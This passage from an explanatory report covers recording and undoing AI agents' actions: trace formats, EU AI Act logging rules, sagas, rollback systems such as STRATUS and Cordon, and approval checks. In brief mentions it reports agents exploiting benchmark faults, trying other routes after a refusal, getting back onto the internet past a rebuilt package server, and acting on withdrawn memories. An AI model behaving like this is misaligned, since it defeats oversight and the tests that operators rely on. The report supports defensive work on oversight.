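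The conventions were still in development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version. One change replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an investigator who searches old traces for the new name will miss entries. Each entry should therefore include the version of its format.

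In Shah and Kathrotia's test, the OpenTelemetry-style trace had no lasting record of approvals, and the checking program wrongly flagged 35% of the normal runs. They suggest sending fuller journal entries through the same tracing system. Companies would then not need to build a second system, provided they exempt the journal from sampling and write each intention as a separate entry.

### Cost, privacy, secrets and unread entries

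Recording an action in a journal takes little time compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to reply, although critics say the overhead of detailed journals is too high. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, writing a protected entry typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The recorder in *Auditable Agents* took 8.3 milliseconds because it also checks each call before allowing it. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, with a thousand entries each, would produce about half a terabyte of data daily.

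Storing what the model read can cost far more, because the program sends the growing history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, saving the whole input every time requires

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, whereas saving each new piece once requires only *kn*. For 200 steps of 2,000 tokens, that is 40.2 million tokens compared with 400,000. The journal can save each piece once and refer to it by its hash. Screenshots remain expensive, since a thousand of them can take up gigabytes.

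Privacy is a stronger objection, because a complete journal contains customers' messages and employees' work. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes and basic details in the chain and store the encrypted content elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an operator can decrypt individual entries for an auditor without revealing the rest.

Encryption also lets an operator delete personal data without breaking an append-only chain. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable but leaves the hashes intact. The operator has to destroy both the entry's key and the key for the whole batch, because anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again. Before destroying the batch key, the operator has to secure the other entries under a new one. Whether this meets European data protection law depends partly on what the remaining details reveal. A plain hash of a phone number, for instance,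 protects very little, since a program can hash every possible number until one matches.

A journal full of working passwords and access keys is a target for intruders, so the recorder should remove them before writing each entry, saving only a key's name and permissions. If a secret gets through, the operator should cancel it immediately, because copies of the entry may already exist, as investigators found when they recovered Hugging Face credentials from public links.

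The last objection is that nobody will read the journal. Anthropic had stored the transcripts of its break-ins for months before it searched them, and a better format alone would not have made anyone look. But separate fields make automatic searches more accurate. In a synthetic incident that Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the proper field returned just that one. An operator can run such searches on every new entry, for example to find a large price cut without an approval, and send the results to someone authorized to stop the agent.

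### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties, like the duty to report incidents, were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Agents that write software or update a shop's prices will usually fall outside both groups.

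Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article states the purpose of logging but doesn't list the fields to record, so a provider could keep logs without lineage and have difficulty tracing a wrong price to an email. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article also doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

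## Undoing an agent's actions

With a good journal, staff can work out which of an agent's actions were wrong. Whether they can undo those actions depends on the kind of action and on what other people have done since.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

| Class | What staff can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file that has a saved copy; changing a price before any customer sees it |
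| Compensable | Take a new action that leads to an acceptable state at a known cost | Charging a card twice, which a refund offsets; booking a courier who charges for cancellation |
| Irreversible | Limit the consequences | Emailing confidential data to a stranger; destroying the only copy of a file |

An undo command doesn't by itself make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have permission to write that state back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. (At PocketOS, Railway still had the deleted data, but Crane could not restore it himself.)

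Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use, adding one class for tools with no effect and another for tools whose effects are hard to recover from. By their draft labels, 62.1% of the tools change nothing and 21.5% do something irreversible. These shares are rough, because Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75, moving 67 of the others to a more severe class.

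An action's class can also depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the browser tab without saving, and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. A rule based only on the tool's name, such as "close tab", will therefore sometimes be wrong.

### Why a database transaction is not enough

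A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, for example, the database subtracts $100 from one account and adds it to another. If the second change fails, the database cancels the first. Until the database commits the changes, making them permanent, it hides them from other users and often locks the records involved.

This works well when a transaction lasts a fraction of a second. An agent that kept one open for three hours could block everyone else who needed the same records. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) described this problem for database jobs that ran for hours or days, such as producing a bank's monthly statements, and delayed shorter transactions.

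A database can't undo what happens outside it. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues point out in *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) that one agent task may edit files, add a database row, update a configuration and call a web service. Engineers know how to restore most of these separately, but restoring them all to the same point in time is difficult, especially while other agents are changing them too.

Even inside the database, many agents have no transaction to cancel. When Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for the SQLite database, it committed each update before returning a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

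### Sagas and failed compensations

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long job into a chain of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step *T* has a compensating action *C* that offsets it. If all *n* steps succeed, the saga is complete. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. The sequence of actions is therefore one of these:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

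Suppose a shop's agent reserves a kettle, charges the customer's card and then tries to book a courier. If the booking fails, the agent refunds the card and releases the kettle. The agent only has to lock the stock records briefly, but other customers can see the effects of the unfinished order. One of them may find the kettle out of stock and buy it elsewhere, and the shop loses that sale even if the agent later releases the kettle. A designer should put any step that can't be undone, such as sending the confirmation email, last.

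Compensations can fail too. If the refund service is briefly offline, the agent can retry, as long as each attempt carries the same identifier so that the service doesn't pay twice. Retrying won't help if the customer has closed the account. The saga is then stuck halfway, and a person has to finish it using a record of which steps and compensations have already run.

Long chains make this more likely. If each compensation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of undoing *j* steps without help is

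$$P(\text{complete undo}) = (1-p)^j$$

If each compensating action had a 2% chance of failing, a figure invented for illustration, an agent would undo 20 steps without a failure only about 67% of the time. Allowing three attempts at each action would raise this to more than 99.9% if every failure were temporary, but retrying would not help when an account has been closed.

### A worked example: 400 records, 30 edits and 12 emails

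In this invented case, an agent at a wholesaler misreads a new pricing policy. At 10:00 it raises the discount on 400 customer records from 5% to 15%. By the time somebody notices, at 15:00, staff have edited 30 of those records:

- 20 edits correct an address or phone number.
- 6 replace the discount with one that a salesperson has agreed with the customer.
- 4 add a price quote calculated from the wrong discount.

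A second agent has also emailed 12 of the customers about their new discount. The last backup dates from 02:00.

| Method | Good edits lost | Errors left | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the backup | 26, plus every other change to the database since 02:00 | 12 emails | A backup from before the mistake |
| Reverse only the agent's writes | None | 4 quotes and 12 emails | The old and new value of each field the agent changed |
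| Reverse the writes and deal with what depended on them | None | None in the records, but 12 customers have read a false offer | All of the above, plus links from each value to its later uses |

Restoring the backup is simple, but if the database kept the list of sent emails, the restored copy won't show which 12 customers need a correction. Staff can avoid most of these losses by restoring the backup to a separate machine and copying only the old discounts from it. This method also helps when the journal lists the records the agent changed but not their earlier values.

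To reverse only the agent's writes, a program checks that each discount is still the one the agent set. For customer 1482 the command is:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET discount = 5
WHERE id = 1482 AND discount = 15;
```

The database checks the condition and makes the change as one operation. It restores 394 of the discounts and leaves the six that staff replaced. A person should look at those six, because the salesperson may have started negotiating from the false 15%. The command can't distinguish an untouched 15% from one that a manager has confirmed. A version number that increases with every edit would show the difference.

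The journal has to record individual fields for this to work. If it saved only whole records, restoring the 30 that staff had edited would erase their edits. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with text files, where restoring a saved copy erased later work in every test in which someone had edited the file since. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions, kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. If both edits were on the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

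Mraz and colleagues propose the most thorough method, which is to reverse the faulty task's writes and every task that read them while unrelated work continues. This needs the kind of lineage graph that a good journal provides. Staff would use the graph to find the four quotes, which they would recalculate, and the 12 emails, which they would correct with another message. That works only if the customer database recorded the links. If the graph treats every edit as dependent on the whole record, the program will reverse all 30 edits, including the corrected phone numbers.

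### GoEX and STRATUS

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build undo into the software around an agent. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so their system lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to reverse the action.

GoEX can undo actions by reversal or versioning. In reversal, a language model writes a command to undo the original, and the system can test both on a small imitation of the database. Versioning holds a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, or saves earlier versions of files with git. It is more reliable but slower, and an open transaction can delay other users. For web services, GoEX records whether a model's suggested undo worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once" for each type of action. Even one failed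 undo can cause permanent loss if the action deleted the only copy of something.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX relies on damage confinement, which means limiting what the agent can reach. It supplies credentials only for services the user's request mentions. The version Patil and colleagues built does this crudely, by searching the request for each service's name. They did not measure how often GoEX's undo commands worked.

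Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied undo to agents that repair faults in cloud services. STRATUS scores the severity of a fault as

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* show how much each matters. A repair then runs as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
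2. One agent carries out a repair of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it has risen, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

In one example from the STRATUS paper, an agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 30. Undoing the installation brings it back to 15, and the agent can try something else. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

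STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab. It solved three when it retried without undoing its failed attempts, and two when it didn't retry. This is good evidence that an agent does better when it undoes a failed attempt before trying again, although 13 problems is a small test and the model, GPT-4o, is old. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In eight problems, it took advantage of test faults that vanished when it restarted the affected program, and real faults often survive a restart.

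The rule also protects only what the severity score measures. An agent that corrupted customer records without triggering an alert would pass the check. STRATUS's results so far come from benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of this research, adds that all reports of success for comparable agents in commercial use come from the companies that built them.

### Holding actions back until the end

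A later system, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of the need for undo by delaying an agent's effects until the task is finished. File changes go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read and build on while everyone else still sees the originals. Messages and requests to outside services go into an outbox. When the task is finished, Cordon checks all the pending effects together, then either releases or discards them.

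Checking an agent's requests together can reveal problems that no single request does. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a check on access rights alone would have permitted it. Cordon detected that the command would delete more files than the policy allowed and discarded the deletions before they reached the real folder.

Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its designers' main test. Imitations of existing safeguards stopped 14, detected five only after the damage, and missed 26. The designers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the result is little evidence of how it handles other risks. They also tested rollback on five failed agent runs. Rollback typically took about four milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks. However, it covers only changes that passed through Cordon,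 and once Cordon has released a message, it can only record the message or help staff compensate for it.

An outbox also causes trouble when an agent needs an answer before it can continue. For example, the agent can't put a flight's booking number in an itinerary while the booking request is still in the outbox. Mraz and colleagues suggest that outside services accept tentative changes, which the agent later confirms or cancels. An airline would hold the seat and return a reservation number at once, and the hold would expire if nobody confirmed it. This would solve the problem, but it is still a proposal, and every service would have to adopt it.

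Other designs focus less on preventing effects than on compensating for them. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans a task, and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. This makes recovery depend on the same kind of model that may have caused the failure. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, recording how reversible each action is but never compensating automatically, because a refund or cancellation is itself a new action that needs permission.

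### What restoring the data leaves behind

An agent that keeps notes between tasks may have saved its misreading of the pricing policy. Staff could restore all 400 records, only for the agent to apply the same wrong discounts a week later. Deleting all its notes would prevent that but would also destroy the useful ones.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that selectively repairs an agent's work after somebody has identified a faulty memory. The program follows recorded links from that memory to the conclusions, actions and later memories that came from it. It keeps any that have independent support, removes memories that still carry the faulty information, and reruns only the steps needed for a new answer. In 150 test cases it produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language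 model judged what to repair. But recurrence matters more to an operator who wants to prevent a second incident, and when the agent used its repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

An agent can also restore information that staff have removed. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents took an unsafe action in 44.2% of 810 trials when withdrawn memories were still available, and in none when a filter blocked those memories. When agents could save their own conclusions after a bad first decision, unsafe actions returned in 7.5% of the next decisions and 12.8% by the third, because the filter did not block the new notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries and search indexes can similarly bring back deleted information.

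Returning an agent itself to a checkpoint creates the opposite problem. Its history can always be cut back to an earlier step, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, but its effects on the world may remain. If staff return the agent to a checkpoint from before it paid a supplier, it may pay again. Staff need to keep a list of completed outside actions where the rollback won't erase it, and the agent has to check that list before acting.

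Restoring a server doesn't make a copied password secret again, so staff have to replace the password. An old backup can also reactivate a key that somebody cancelled after the backup was made, so staff must repeat any cancellations made since then. Even a clean server with new credentials may not be enough, as OpenAI found when agents got back onto the internet through its rebuilt package server.

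Other agents may have already acted on the bad data. If one agent is issuing invoices while staff reverse another's discounts, some invoices may include the discount and others may not. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's work may therefore require coordination with the rest. When an action has affected another company, staff can usually only ask that company to reverse it. A supplier that has already shipped an order may agree to take it back, but restoring the wholesaler's backup won't recall the shipment.

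### Approval before irreversible actions

An agent should get a person's approval or wait before taking an action that nobody can undo, because a short delay is usually less harmful than a permanent loss.

The main objection to asking people for approval is that they stop paying attention. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August 2026 when the company made an automatic check the default for many users of its coding agent. Users approved 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more revealing experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.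 Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But reports of real damage support it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the command's effects clear (some reports involved both). Without automatic approval, some users would have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session.

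Requiring approval also slows an agent down considerably. An agent working overnight may stop at midnight to ask a question and wait until morning for an answer. Users who approve actions automatically aren't necessarily inattentive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often.

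Requiring approval for only a few types of action, as defenders of approval propose, would interrupt the agent less but miss more harm, a rough test on Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs suggests. In 1,209 ordinary runs, requiring approval for most changes would have interrupted the agent 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run. Requiring it only for high-severity actions would have reduced this to 1,087. In 29 other runs, an attacker had misled the agent into a harmful action that the researchers could identify. The broad rule would have required approval for 18 of those actions, and the narrow rule for only nine.

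A third rule, which also asked before the agent contacted an unapproved outside address once it had read any data, would have caught all 29 with just nine more interruptions than the broad rule. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. So the number of questions can stay small, but operators have to choose them by what an action could do in context, and a list of alarming-looking commands is a poor guide to that. (These were attacks, and honest mistakes may follow a different pattern.)

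Asking for approval less often won't by itself make people read the requests, since even Anthropic's fresh testers blocked only about one dangerous command in six. Better requests may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they look harder when they can see the purpose of the work. But a plan won't mention a deletion the agent decides on later, so it can't replace a check at the moment of the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing in each request whether the user could recover from the action. It also notes that agents try another route after a refusal. A check therefore has to cover every way of producing an effect, such as deleting customer data, rather than one command.

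An automatic check can do most of the screening, and a tired reviewer adds little to it. Of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check let through, the testers had blocked only six. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if these reviews are rare enough that people take them seriously.

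Delaying an action makes the reviewer's job easier, because they don't have to recognise the danger in the few seconds before clicking a button. Delay works only if a person or a monitor discovers the mistake in time, and it suits a marketing email better than an urgent payment. If the wholesaler had held the 12 emails until the next morning, staff could have cancelled all of them when they found the wrong discounts at 15:00.
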